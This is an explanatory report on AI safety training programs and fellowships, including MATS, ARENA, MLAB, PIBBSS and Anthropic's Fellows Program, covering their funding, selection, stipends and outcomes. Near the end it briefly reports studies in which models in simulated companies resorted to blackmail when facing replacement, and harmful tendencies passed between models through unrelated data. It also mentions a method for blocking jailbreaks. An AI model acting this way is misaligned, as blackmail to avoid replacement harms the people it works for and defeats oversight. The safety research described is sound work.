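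The organiser blamed the recruitment more than the idea. Refine had advertised on websites and in chat groups of the effective altruism and rationalist communities, so its applicants resembled people already in the field, and it was never going to attract linguists or sociologists. It is hard to conclude much more from five participants over three months, since few doctoral students develop a radically new research agenda that quickly. Conjecture did not run a second cohort.

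*Announcing the PIBBSS Summer Research Fellowship* invited people from evolutionary biology, linguistics, legal theory, media studies and other fields that study complex or intelligent behaviour. The organisers reasoned that alignment researchers often borrow ideas from such fields but rarely have time to learn them properly, while experts in those fields usually know nothing about alignment and have no professional reason to study it.

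To avoid shallow analogies, the organisers asked alignment researchers to propose projects they would be willing to supervise, then looked for fellows with the right expertise. One proposal drew on an ecological pattern: rainforests, which have plenty of energy, contain many species that feed in fairly simple ways, while places with little energy have fewer species, but some of them find food in more flexible and intelligent ways. The project would examine whether this pattern holds widely and whether it could help answer a long-running question in AI about whether future systems will be a few general agents or many specialised services.

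PIBBSS chose 20 fellows from 121 applicants, and only four of them already had technical knowledge of AI risk. They could work anywhere and met at two retreats, near Oxford and Prague. The organisers judged that between 6 and 10 fellows made interesting progress. Eight of the ten mentors who answered a survey thought the fellowship was at least as good a use of their time as what they would otherwise have done. But the fellows had published little by the end, partly because many were academics who wanted to produce a full paper instead of a forum post. Projects about current machine learning systems went worst, since most of the fellows working on them lacked the relevant background.

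PIBBSS also needed many more mentors for its size, one for every 1.4 fellows compared with one for every 4.4 at MATS. MATS could therefore grow faster with the same number of senior researchers. Its scholars were also easier for existing organisations to use, because they had learned to work on problems those organisations already cared about.

Kidd did not think this made PIBBSS unnecessary. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, which explains a $25,000 grant in 2024, Kidd wrote that MATS selected scholars to suit established mentors, not for their original ideas, and was too short to train people who might start new lines of research, which could take one to two years. Kidd considered PIBBSS a riskier investment that might prove valuable if the mainstream approaches failed. Nora Ammann, who co-founded PIBBSS and had recently stepped down as its leader, replied that she had not been entirely happy with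 its research output in the first two years. She had seen many intriguing theories come to nothing because nobody had found a way to test them, and she now wanted fellows to check their ideas against real systems earlier.

PIBBSS is still recruiting from other sciences. *Apply to the Inaugural PIBBSS Winter Research Fellowship* (2026) advertises a program of about three months in Cape Town, starting in November 2026.

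## Why did engineering bootcamps appear in 2022?

Neither the reading-group courses nor the first round of MATS taught newcomers to train a neural network. This was a serious gap by 2021, because safety teams had begun experimenting on large language models (networks trained to predict the next word of a text) and needed people who could write and debug the code. Redwood Research ran the first Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in January 2022. Other groups adapted its exercises, and the best-known successor, ARENA in London, held its ninth run in October and November 2026.

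### The shortage of engineers

Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers could mostly only predict what might go wrong with a powerful general system. GPT-3 was limited, but it could do a surprising range of tasks, and some of the problems they feared might already be present in it. *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* (2021), a recruiting post by Anthropic engineer Andy Jones, explains why the field now needed skilled software engineers. Experiments on a real model required a lot of custom software, with some projects running to millions of lines of code, and few people in AI safety had experience with software on that scale. Researchers could no longer write a rough prototype and leave engineers to tidy it up, because the prototype itself now took serious engineering.

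Jones proposed testing whether a person could, with a few weeks' work, add a feature to a major machine learning library or fix a serious bug in one. In a message to a mailing list for women in machine learning, Jones wrote that all of Anthropic's research came down to this kind of work. As a recruiter, Jones had an interest in saying so, but several other safety organisations had told Jones the same. Jones had also meant to publish advice on how to reach that standard, but found the subject much harder than expected.

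### Redwood's bootcamp

Redwood borrowed its method from commercial coding schools. Buck Shlegeris, then its chief technology officer, had taught at MIRI's workshops for programmers and had enjoyed his time at App Academy, one such school. He designed MLAB's curriculum with Ned Ruggeri, who co-founded App Academy.

Redwood Research and Lightcone Infrastructure's *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley* advertised about 20 places for a bootcamp running from 3 to 22 January 2022. Lightcone, the co-organiser, runs LessWrong. Twenty-eight people took part. The hosts paid for their travel, housing and food, and gave each a desktop computer set up for machine learning.

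According to *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley* (Shlegeris and Nadeau, 2022), participants programmed in pairs for about eight hours a day, five or six days a week, on top of lectures and readings. They already had to be strong programmers and know about a year's worth of university mathematics. Three weeks is enough to teach a good programmer some machine learning, but not to turn a beginner into the engineer Jones was looking for.

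| Stage | Exercises at the first MLAB |
|---|---|
| Preparation | Handling arrays of numbers in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library |
| Week 1 | Write a program that renders images; rebuild an image-recognition network; write the algorithms that train networks; build a small copy of PyTorch |
| Week 2 | Build the language models BERT and GPT-2; train them further for new tasks; study what happens inside GPT-2 |
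| Week 3 | Spread a large model over several processors; train systems by reward, including language models |
| Week 4 (optional) | A project of one's own; question sessions with alignment researchers |

Participants were surprised by how little the exercises covered alignment. Shlegeris thought that alignment research on language models required basically the same skills as understanding the models in general, so people might as well study the models first. He also preferred small exercises to reading papers or reproducing whole ones, because people find out much sooner whether they have got something right. But this training is just as useful for making AI more powerful. Redwood guarded against this mainly through its admissions process, which strongly favoured people who wanted to work on alignment or another effective altruist cause.

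Redwood hired three participants and three teaching assistants from the first run, and a fourth participant turned down an offer. That is a high yield given that about two thirds of the participants were students who could not start a job straight away. Shlegeris and Nadeau planned the second run for about 40 people, from 15 August to 2 September.

### A day spent building GPT-2

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Building it takes about a day, and the exercise was part of MLAB and later ARENA.

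The model first turns each word (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word) into a list of numbers, 768 of them in the smallest version. The hard part to program is attention, the step in which information from earlier words changes how the model processes the current one. From each word's list, the code computes three shorter lists of 64 numbers: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. To find how relevant word *j* is to word *i*, it multiplies the query of *i* by the key of *j*, number by number, adds up the results and divides by the square root of 64:

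score(*i*, *j*) = (*qᵢ* · *kⱼ*) / 8

A function called softmax converts each word's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The output for word *i* is the weighted average of all the values.

Suppose the text is "The cat sat", and the scores for "cat" are 1 for "The", 1 for "cat" itself and 3 for "sat". Softmax gives "sat" 79% of the weight, so the model can look up the word after "cat" when it is supposed to be learning to predict it. The code therefore has to set the score of every later word to minus infinity before applying softmax, which leaves "The" and "cat" with 50% each.

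If a participant forgets this mask, the program still runs without an error message and its training results look excellent, but it writes nonsense when there are no later words to copy from. At MLAB, participants checked their code by loading the real model's parameters, the numbers that OpenAI's training had produced, into it. If they had made a mistake anywhere, the output would differ from the original model's and they would have to find out why.

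One ARENA participant in 2026 felt they had learned months' worth of work in a few hours. According to ARENA, their group's average confidence in building a small one-layer transformer rose from 6.6 to 9.2 out of 10 over the course.

### REMIX

In the winter of 2022–23, Redwood Research tried putting newcomers to work on real research through the Redwood Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX). Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations. In *Apply to the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX)*, Nadeau and colleagues (2022) hoped that a larger group working in parallel would explain many more behaviours than Redwood had so far. Participants did not need to bring a research plan, because Redwood staff directed the work by default.

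REMIX participants followed the example of one of Redwood's earlier studies, which examined the smallest GPT-2. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model usually picks "Mary" as the next word. The study identified which parts of the network detect the repeated name and which copy the other one. Participants looked for similar explanations and tested them with a method called causal scrubbing. An explanation implies that many of the network's internal values don't affect the behaviour. The researcher replaces those values with ones from other sentences, and if the model's answers get worse, the explanation has missed something.

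Redwood Research pointed out that controlled experiments on a network are relatively easy, while people knew relatively little about the structures inside. So a newcomer with good software had some chance of finding something new. REMIX was closer to a mentored research program than to a bootcamp. Redwood's own research was moving away from interpretability, and it ran no more bootcamps after REMIX.

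### From MLAB to ARENA

Redwood had not published its exercises, although several people asked for them under the announcement of the second MLAB, including one who wanted to run an unofficial version in Finland. Local groups used them anyway. In early 2023, after bootcamps in Cambridge, Berkeley and Boston, Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *Apply to the Cambridge ML for Alignment Bootcamp (CaMLAB)* advertised a two-week version for people with no machine learning experience. *Apply to a small iteration of MLAB in Oxford* advertised another for about ten people.

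Callum McDougall founded ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), which drew on both MLAB and a course by the researcher Jacob Hilton. ARENA's report on its second run describes a six-week program in the early summer of 2023 that included a section on training models at scale. Later runs replaced that section with one on evaluations, which test what an AI system can do or tends to do. An early Open Philanthropy grant to ARENA was $18,800, while Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) records one of £817,200. If the larger grant paid for three runs of 28 people, it came to nearly £10,000 per person, more than 20 times what BlueDot's 2022 course cost per student.

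ARENA's autumn 2026 run lasted from 5 October to 6 November at the London Initiative for Safe AI. ARENA expected to accept about 30 people and covered their travel, housing and meals, but paid no stipend. Applicants filled in a form, took a coding test and had an interview. The working day is from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m. It starts with a lecture, and participants then program in pairs. Every evening they fill in a short form, and an algorithm uses their answers to pair them with people they work well with.

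The table shows the course's structure and the results from the summer 2026 run. Participants rated their own skill out of 10 before and after the course, and estimated how long they would have needed to learn each week's material alone.

| Week | Subject | Before | After | Weeks needed alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (optional) | Basics of neural networks | 5.7 | 8.0 | 2.6 |
| 1 | Transformers and interpretability | 3.7 | 6.3 | 2.4 |
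| 2 | Reinforcement learning (training by reward) | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| 3 | Evaluations of language models | 3.7 | 7.3 | 1.3 |
| 4 | A one-week project | – | – | – |

By these estimates, four weeks of teaching saved about five and a half weeks of private study. The saving was smallest for evaluations, where participants complained that the exercises were less polished and gave less immediate feedback. One participant said the main benefit was the structure and motivation to learn the material at all, which a comparison of study time cannot measure.

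ARENA publishes more about its results than most programs do, but its ratings measure participants' confidence, and nobody tested their skills at the end. Overall enjoyment is even weaker evidence of what they learned. The average was 9.7 out of 10 in ARENA's previous run and 8.8 in the summer, when participants slept without air conditioning in a heatwave and spent 40 minutes getting to the office. The summer group also weren't beginners. Twelve of the 26 who finished had a PhD or were studying for one, and all six who had full-time safety jobs lined up had secured them before the course.

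### Shorter camps

ML4Good, which began in 2022, runs nine-day residential camps for people who live in or near the host region. *Spring '26 bootcamps* lists camps in Western Europe, South Africa and Canada, offered with local partners. ML4Good now has a governance and strategy track as well as the technical one, and it scheduled camps in France for September and October (ML4Good, 2026). It looks for people who have taken a first step, such as a BlueDot course, and want help with the next one.

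This purpose differs from MLAB's. *Experience report ML4Good AI governance bootcamp Lyon May* is by a project manager with no background in machine learning who wanted to find out whether the arguments about AI risk held up in discussion with people who took them seriously. A participant in the 2025 French camp, commenting on *My experience at ML4Good AI safety bootcamp*, said they had left with a step-by-step plan for contributing to the field. People who write such reports are probably among the more satisfied participants. Still, nine days seems long enough to make a decision about one's career, though it is short for learning to build and train models.

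### Should people still learn to write the code?

AI systems can now write most of the code that MLAB's participants wrote by hand. In early 2026, *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, written by a MATS research manager who had been both a participant and a teaching assistant at ARENA, argued that the course was teaching the wrong things. The course's exercises were small and self-contained, with one right answer and ready-made tests. Researchers have to decide what experiment to run, set up the computers for it and direct an AI system that writes the code. The proposal would have applicants learn ARENA's existing material beforehand, then spend a preparatory week on modern tools and four weeks on short research projects.

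An ARENA alumnus who had also completed MATS mostly agreed. The alumnus wrote that the most valuable material would fit into a week and that coding agents could now handle many of the details. They said solving the exercises had not noticeably improved their research, but the confidence, friendships and contact with researchers had helped.

James Hindmarch, who leads ARENA, liked the idea of research sprints as a separate program. He expected them to teach more than ARENA if everyone had learned the material first, but doubted that enough people would, because they generally struggle to work through it alone. He added that many other programs already offered research, while fewer taught skills. An organiser of ARBOx, a two-week Oxford bootcamp that uses ARENA's material, also wanted the sprints to follow such courses, not replace them.

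They also disagreed about whether ARENA improves participants or mainly identifies good ones. At least four ARBOx participants had gone on to selective fellowships after only two weeks of training, and the proposal suggested that they would probably have got in anyway. Hindmarch replied that a structured course might have made them better applicants. In unpublished work, ARENA had looked at applicants near the borderline for admission and found that attending made a difference to what they did later, though he acknowledged that having ARENA on their CVs could explain this.

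The attention mask is a good reason to keep some of the old exercises. A coding agent can write GPT-2 in minutes, but someone still has to notice when a program runs without errors yet computes the wrong thing, and people who have made that mistake know where to look. Learning to do this doesn't require weeks of exercises with known answers. ARBOx spends three of its ten days on a project. None of the 19 respondents to a survey after its second run wanted a shorter course, and five wanted a longer one.

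ARENA has so far changed its subjects more than its method. For summer 2026 it added exercises on why models misbehave, on interpreting models that reason in words, and on AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it may be working against its users. When ARENA asked participants what else they wanted, training in working with coding agents was among the most frequent requests.

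## How did the programs become professional organisations after 2023?

At the end of 2023, MATS was still a project inside another nonprofit. By late 2026 it was an independent charity with permanent staff in Berkeley and London, three cohorts a year and a salaried program for experienced researchers. Other fellowships grew too, and each came to suit somewhat different newcomers. Participants can now expect decent pay and organised support, but getting in takes much more work.

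### From sponsored project to employer

BERI had received donations on MATS's behalf since the pilot. According to MATS's *Financial Transparency*, the program became an independent charity in 2024 and now also controls a British company. *Financial Transparency* lists cash donations totaling about $6.2 million for 2024 and $20.9 million for 2025. Some of the 2025 money probably paid for later cohorts, so spending may have grown less sharply than donations.

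MATS remained reliant on its main funder after becoming legally independent. Open Philanthropy gave it $3,382,029 in June 2024 for two cohorts (*MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*). In 2025, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving) and Good Ventures provided about 96% of MATS's donations.

The money paid for permanent staff. MATS employs nearly 30 research managers, as well as staff for computing, finance, security and fellows' well-being. Many of the research managers came from other careers. One analysed data for the Seattle Mariners baseball team for seven years, and another was an American diplomat for a decade. MATS has advertised a job directing the program at $155,000 to $210,000 a year, while Open Philanthropy's grants for the entire 2021 pilot totalled $195,000. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research is on MATS's board.

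### What research managers do

The research managers replaced the confidential coaches of 2023. MATS tried the role that autumn with scholars mentored by Ethan Perez of Anthropic. Every week, a staff member asked each scholar how the project was going, what was holding it up, how much computing power they needed and whether they had any feedback for Perez. The staff member then sent Perez a summary. Perez said the summaries gave him almost all the value of his own one-to-one check-ins, and he wished they had started sooner.

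MATS extended the arrangement to most mentors in the winter of 2023–24, then asked them what size of grant would have been equally valuable. The median answer was $3,000 and the average $5,900. Scholars valued their meetings at a median of $1,000. The median mentor gained only four productive hours over the ten weeks, but mentors also mentioned problems they would otherwise have discovered late or not at all, which may help explain the $3,000 valuation. In one case, a research manager told a mentor that the scholars wanted individual meetings, and the mentor stopped holding group meetings.

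These answers came from about 15 people responding to a hypothetical question, and nobody had to pay. A more practical sign is that every mentor who answered wanted to keep working with a research manager, though one wanted a different manager. More than half said they would probably not have found the time to do the work themselves.

Scholars had less privacy with research managers than with the old coaches, who had told mentors nothing. Research managers were supposed to share information only with the scholar's consent, and MATS had a separate community manager for conflicts and personal difficulties. Mentors' most common suggestion about skills was that research managers should have more research experience. Many current research managers have doctorates, though often in subjects such as neuroscience. According to MATS's *Summer 2025*, they meet most fellows and mentors every week.

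### Longer stays and a third cohort

The extension grew along with the staff. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports 36 scholars in a four-month extension, up from 26 in the previous one. Three quarters of them published something, which could be a paper, a forum post or a body of code. The extension now lasts 6 to 12 months, and MATS says about 75% of fellows continue into it. Most fellows therefore spend about nine months or more in the program, starting with the summer in Berkeley or London.

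In 2022, MATS had more than four scholars for every mentor. In summer 2025 it had 98 fellows and 57 mentors, and it chose the mentors from 115 candidates. MATS's *Summer 2026* gives 120 fellows and 100 mentors for the following year. Mentors' time is still valuable, but MATS no longer has to organise the program around a few willing researchers.

Kidd, now MATS's chief executive, set out plans for a residency and a third cohort each year while raising money for 2026. The first autumn cohort ran from 28 September to 4 December 2026. A third cohort gives rejected applicants another chance within months and gives people with fixed academic terms or notice periods more choice of dates.

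The stipend fell after 2022 and has only partly recovered:

| Cohort | Stipend | Approximate weekly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022, Berkeley phase | $16,000 for about 8 weeks | $2,000 |
| Summer 2023 | $40 an hour | $1,600 |
| Winter 2023–24 | $30 an hour | $1,200 |
| Summer 2026 | $15,000 for 12 weeks | $1,250 |
| Autumn 2026 | $5,000 a month | $1,250 |
| Winter 2027 | $6,400 a month | $1,600 |
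| Summer 2027 | $19,200 for about 12 weeks | $1,600 |

The last three rows come from MATS's autumn call, its winter call and its latest application page. The weekly rates assume that MATS counts four weeks as a month, as it did when it described $30 an hour as $4,800 a month. This probably explains why Larkin's directory lists MATS's $5,000 stipend as about $5,400. Fellows also get housing, meals, travel and a computing budget, which will be $24,000 per person in summer 2027.

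MATS cut its stipend in 2023 after asking former scholars the lowest amount they would have accepted. Their answers averaged $2,160 a month, and 35% said they would have come without a stipend. MATS calculated that the lower stipend let it take about 18 more people that winter. But the survey could not include anyone who had stayed away because the original stipend was too low. By the time MATS raised its stipend for 2027, AI companies were running their own fellowships, and MATS may have needed to compete with them.

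### A salary for up to two years

In August 2026, MATS opened applications for the MATS Residency, which pays researchers to follow their own agenda for 6 to 24 months. MATS's *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk* gives a salary range of $155,000 to $285,000 a year, depending on seniority, experience and the local cost of living. Residents also get health insurance, a pension scheme, paid leave, help with visas and up to $25,000 towards moving. They can work in Berkeley, London or Washington, and must spend at least a third of their time in one of the offices.

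There are three tracks:

| Track | Length | Intended for |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 6–24 months | Experienced people from other fields, such as professors or security specialists, who need time to move into AI safety |
| Anchor | 1–2 years | Independent safety researchers who want a long-term post without taking a PhD or academic job |
| Incubation | 6–24 months | People starting a new line of research or an organisation |

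The Anchor track resembles FHI's Research Scholars Programme, where several scholars had struggled with so much freedom, but MATS has added more checks. According to MATS's *How it works*, a panel reviews the evidence a resident has produced after each block of research, which typically lasts 12 weeks. MATS's advisers sit on this panel, although MATS calls them a resource, not overseers. Founders on the Incubation track must also state in advance what would make them stop or change course, according to MATS's *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation*.

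Unlike the summer 2022 grants, which were for trying out research, the residency is a job. Even the lowest residency salary is about 1.6 times what the Berkeley grants would have paid over a full year, though the grants came with free housing. A resident in the middle of the range would earn $220,000 a year, as much as ten of the 2022 scholars received combined.

MATS plans to take up to 30 residents a year. At that average salary, their pay alone would cost $6.6 million, slightly more than all the cash donations MATS received in 2024. The case for spending this much is that some work takes too long for a fellowship, as Kidd argued in 2024. It is too early to judge whether the residency works, because MATS was due to make its first offers in late December 2026 and the first residents will start in early 2027.

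### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

Until 2025, each MATS stream reviewed its own applicants, which could duplicate a lot of work. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* is by an applicant who interviewed with 12 mentors in 2024, received offers from five and then took a different opportunity. MATS added some central review for the winter of 2026 and made the process fully central that summer.

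An unusually detailed account is *MATS fellow selection* (2026), a set of 31 statistical analyses dated 10 May 2026. Its web pages name no author or publisher, so it isn't certain that MATS published it. It uses applicants' records, mentors' private ratings and an alumni survey, and recommends changes for the autumn cohort, so someone working for or with MATS very probably wrote it. One of the analyses, *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, gives these numbers:

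| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Received a test, interview or ranking from at least one stream | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

An AI language model carried out the first screen and removed about 200 people who clearly fell short. For applicants interested in experimental work, by far the largest group, a language model then scored research skill, technical ability and soft skills against written rubrics. The overall score was:

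score = 0.50 × research + 0.35 × technical + 0.15 × soft skills

Machine learning engineering made up half of the technical mark, software engineering 30% and mathematics 20%. MATS multiplied the research mark by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to their chosen streams, 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring area and 0.6 if it was distant. An applicant who earned 8 out of 10 for everything would score 8 overall with directly relevant experience, but 6.4 with distant experience, because the research mark would fall to 4.8. MATS says it looks for people whom traditional routes overlook, but this formula made it harder for some of them to reach a mentor.

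According to the analysis, roughly the top 600 applicants went on to the mentors. The exact number was 638 on the experimental track and 804 across all tracks. These applicants then applied to particular streams, whose mentors could set tests or hold interviews before ranking the people they wanted.

*Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* concludes that the score was mainly useful for removing weak applications. In random pairs of one applicant whom mentors ranked and one whom they didn't, the ranked applicant had the higher score 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among applicants who had already reached the mentors, this fell to 68%. One formula also had to serve mentors with different priorities. Those working on interpretability cared a lot about mathematics and research skill, while those studying the control of AI systems cared more about software engineering and soft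 skills.

### The coding test that predicted admission

For several cohorts, MATS had used a commercial programming test from CodeSignal. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares applicants' scores with their outcomes in the three cohorts before summer 2026. When an admitted applicant was paired with one who wasn't admitted, the admitted applicant had the higher score 70% to 78% of the time. Among participants, however, scores had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings, with correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match).

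The analyst recommended dropping the test or giving it less weight. That may be right, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because mentors could rate only the people MATS had admitted. Most of them had done well on the test, so differences in their scores could explain little of the difference in their ratings. Anyone admitted with a poor score must usually have impressed a mentor in another way. Good programmers and people with other strengths could therefore receive equally high ratings, even if programming skill helped everyone. The results show that the test could not pick out the best fellows among those admitted, but not how the rejected applicants would have done.

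The same limitation applies to the rest of the application. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combined test scores, education and, where available, reviewers' marks for things such as research independence. Together these explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in the three cohorts, although the paper's overall summary gives a maximum of about 25%. Each figure comes from fewer than 70 people, and fitting several factors to so few people tends to overstate how much they explain. The ratings are also imprecise. Mentors marked fellows on four qualities, but fellows who did well on one usually did well on all of them, which suggests that mentors mostly recorded a general impression.

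Even so, MATS seems much better at identifying people who are unlikely to succeed than at ranking strong applicants. A narrow rejection is therefore only weak evidence of someone's ability as a researcher.

MATS still tests applicants' coding, and now describes a coding assessment of three to five hours for those who reach that stage. An applicant accepted for autumn 2026 took a new test on judging the output of language models and one on research taste, meaning judgement about which ideas to pursue.

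### A division of labour

MATS is the largest full-time fellowship, but it is not the best one for everyone. The others differ in how much time they require and when participants find out what they will work on.

| Program | How participants work | How it selects them |
|---|---|---|
| SPAR | Remote and part-time, 5–20 hours a week for three months; unpaid | Essays and interviews for particular projects |
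| LASR Labs | In person in London; paid | A machine learning test and an interview; projects come after admission |
| Pivotal | In person; paid | A video interview, a mentor's work task and a personal interview |
| ERA | In person in Cambridge; paid | Recorded answers, then an interview about AI safety in general |
| Astra Fellowship | In person in Berkeley for about six months; paid | A research task, sometimes a work test, and an interview with the host |

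SPAR, which the nonprofit Kairos now runs, is the easiest of these programs to combine with a degree or job. In spring 2026, it offered more than 130 projects, which it called the largest round of any AI safety research fellowship. Neither participants nor mentors have to move, which makes it easier to offer so many projects. According to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*, participants present their work to safety organisations at the end.

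LASR Labs puts people into teams after admission and matches each team with a project. This suits someone who wants research experience and has no strong preference about the subject, but someone with a definite idea could end up working on something else. By contrast, Pivotal applicants answer questions for particular mentors. Pivotal expanded from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025.

Astra is the closest to MATS, and Kidd says that former MATS staff helped refound it. Its hosts include Redwood Research, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI Security Institute. *Programs Directory*, an unofficial personal list by vivekstills, gives its length as about six months. If that is right, Astra's main phase would be about twice as long as MATS's, leaving participants more time to finish a piece of research before having to apply for anything else.

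### Is it worth applying?

yeedrag, who blogs under that name, applied to seven programs and recorded the time spent on each. SPAR took 9 hours, MATS 22, Astra 17.5, ERA 3.5 and LASR Labs 4. With two others, the total was about 60 hours. SPAR, Astra and ERA made offers, while MATS, the most time-consuming, did not. ERA was among the quickest, and yeedrag thought its process was the best because the questions prompted deeper thought about AI safety.

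*My MATS 11.0 application experience*, an account of applying for autumn 2026, describes 35 to 40 hours of work, though the author thought a similar applicant could manage with about 24. The author applied to nine streams, wrote about 4,500 words for them in roughly a week, and then heard nothing for several weeks. OpenAI's stream accepted the author after a 25-minute interview, and the other eight rejected them. Astra and OpenAI's own fellowship had already turned the author down. With only a few days to decide, the author gave up a place on a master's course in machine learning and cancelled their housing.

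*Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, a post from Pivotal, provides a calculator for this decision. If an application takes five hours and the applicant values an hour at £20, applying costs £100. With a 3.5% chance of success, that is worthwhile if a place is worth more than about £2,900 to the applicant. Many people would value a paid fellowship at more than that, so they are right to apply.

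Applying can make sense for each applicant but still waste a lot of time overall. If the 804 people who reached MATS's mentors in summer 2026 spent only 15 hours each, they spent about 12,000 hours, or roughly six years of full-time work, competing for 126 offers. Some of that time was useful practice in thinking about research, but much of the work probably repeated what the same people had written for other programs.

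Organisers have made parts of the application process easier. Pivotal has shortened its main form, which it expects to take most people under an hour, though MATS still tells applicants to set aside a few hours for its first form. Astra accepted yeedrag's test score and references from MATS. *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* suggests giving a letter of recommendation to strong candidates who narrowly miss a place, so that the next fellowship does not have to assess them from scratch. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* asks organisers at least to tell rejected applicants what they could do next, and offers templates.

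The programs' reliability has improved less evenly than their pay. One applicant, yeedrag, encountered three ordinary administrative mistakes in a single year. SPAR mistakenly rejected yeedrag from every project, even though two mentors had wanted to work with them, and corrected this only after the mentors got in touch. CHAI invited everyone to the second stage, then sent many of them a rejection an hour later. Another program, MARS, revealed the names of everyone it had rejected in that round.

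Visa sponsorship is a clearer gain, because about half of MATS's fellows come from outside the United States. MATS can sponsor J-1 visas, which let foreign researchers take part in Berkeley. It suggests London to people who have trouble getting a J-1, but it doesn't help with British visas, so this option is little use to someone who would need one.

Credentials still matter a lot. *MATS fellow selection* found that, among references, those from AI safety organisations best predicted whether mentors would rank an applicant. Such a reference may be informative, but it is easiest to get after taking part in another program. Encouragingly, the autumn applicant had no machine learning experience on their CV, but they did have a published mathematics paper written with a well-known researcher.

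People can therefore spend a long time moving between temporary positions. One of MATS's London research managers took a BlueDot course in 2024, attended ML4Good in 2025, and then completed MATS and its extension before joining the staff. A commenter on *Stop applying and get to work* warned that people with children or student debts may be unable to leave paid work for a series of short fellowships, and said others had felt pressure to do so. The residency's salary would remove much of that risk, but MATS does not offer the residency to people who are new to research.

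## When and why did AI companies start their own fellowships?

Anthropic launched a safety fellowship in December 2024, nearly a decade after MIRI's first summer program, and OpenAI announced one in April 2026. Both companies said they wanted to help more people do safety research. A fellowship also lets a company see how someone works for several months before offering them a job. MIRI's workshops once served a similar purpose on a smaller scale.

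### OpenAI's scholars

OpenAI had trained newcomers before, but in AI research generally. In the summer of 2018, its Scholars program paid people from groups underrepresented in the field $7,500 a month for three months. It also gave each of them $25,000 in Amazon cloud computing credits and a mentor, who spoke to them by video for at least an hour a week. All eight people in the first cohort finished a project, and OpenAI remarked on how quickly experienced software developers had become machine learning practitioners. The same year, OpenAI also ran a paid six-month apprenticeship called OpenAI Fellows.

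Safety played little part in OpenAI's Scholars program. The 2019 projects that OpenAI lists include robotic manipulation, reasoning about language, and sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative). The program's wider aim was to make the field more diverse. When OpenAI invited applications for 2019, it also promised participants a job interview at the end and hoped to hire some of them, as it had from the first cohort. The format was close to that of the later safety fellowships, with a stipend, computing credits, a company mentor and a project to show at the end.

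### Anthropic's pilot

Anthropic launched its Fellows Program in December 2024, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. The program began as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, whom Anthropic planned to match with mentors and projects in March 2025. Fellows worked full-time for six months and received $2,100 a week. Anthropic also budgeted about $10,000 a month per fellow for computing and other research costs.

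Anthropic gave two main reasons for starting its fellowship. The company thought the field needed a broader pool of researchers, and it knew of many talented people interested in safety but unsure how to move into it. Its staff had also completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators in the previous year, many of which appeared at leading conferences. Anthropic concluded that it could speed up its own safety work by supporting people trying such research for the first time, whatever their experience.

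Independent programs were already trying to fill the same gap, and Anthropic researchers were mentoring in them. But a company that runs its own program can choose the participants, set its length and focus on its own research priorities. Anthropic particularly wanted mid-career technical professionals, and aimed for every fellow to be first or joint first author of a paper by the end of the program.

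An outside recruitment firm, not Anthropic, employed the fellows, according to a copy of the 2025 advertisement on the job site FindRoles, and they could get health insurance and a retirement plan. They worked remotely or in shared offices in Berkeley or London, and visited Anthropic occasionally. Their experiments used open-source models and public APIs, which let any paying customer's software use a company's models, so in principle a well-funded outsider could have run the same experiments. Fellows gained money, project ideas and a weekly meeting with an Anthropic researcher.

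### What the fellows produced

Anthropic mentors pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and develop it with the mentor. In one of the best-known projects, fellows placed 16 leading models in simulated companies where they could send emails and read sensitive information. Models from several developers sometimes resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or their goals conflicted with the company's.

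Another project found what the fellows called subliminal learning. They had a model that preferred owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a second model on those numbers. The second model also came to prefer owls, although the numbers had no apparent connection to owls. Harmful tendencies passed between models in the same way, even after strict filtering of the data, but only if both models had started from the same base model.

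Some of the work went directly into Anthropic's products. One fellow developed a method for blocking jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Given only a handful of examples, the method can block a whole class of similar attacks. Anthropic made it a key part of the protections around its more capable models. An outside researcher with the same idea would have had to persuade the company to use it.

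Anthropic has described the program's results differently over time:

| Statement | Research | Jobs at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| On the first cohort | Over 80% produced papers | Over 40% joined full-time |
| January 2026, on previous cohorts | Over 80% produced papers | Over 40% received a full-time offer |
| June 2026 | Over 80% produced papers in one earlier cohort | 25–50% received a full-time offer |
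| Autumn 2026 | Over 65% published work | Over 35% of past cohorts joined full-time |

Gravityer's *Anthropic Fellows Program for AI safety research*, a copy of an Anthropic page, preserves the statement about the first cohort. That statement is consistent with what Anthropic wrote in January 2026 if nearly everyone who received an offer accepted. The most recent fellows have had less time to publish, which may explain the lower publication figure in Anthropic's call for its January 2027 cohort. But by June Anthropic was attributing the 80% to only one cohort, so some of the others probably produced fewer papers.

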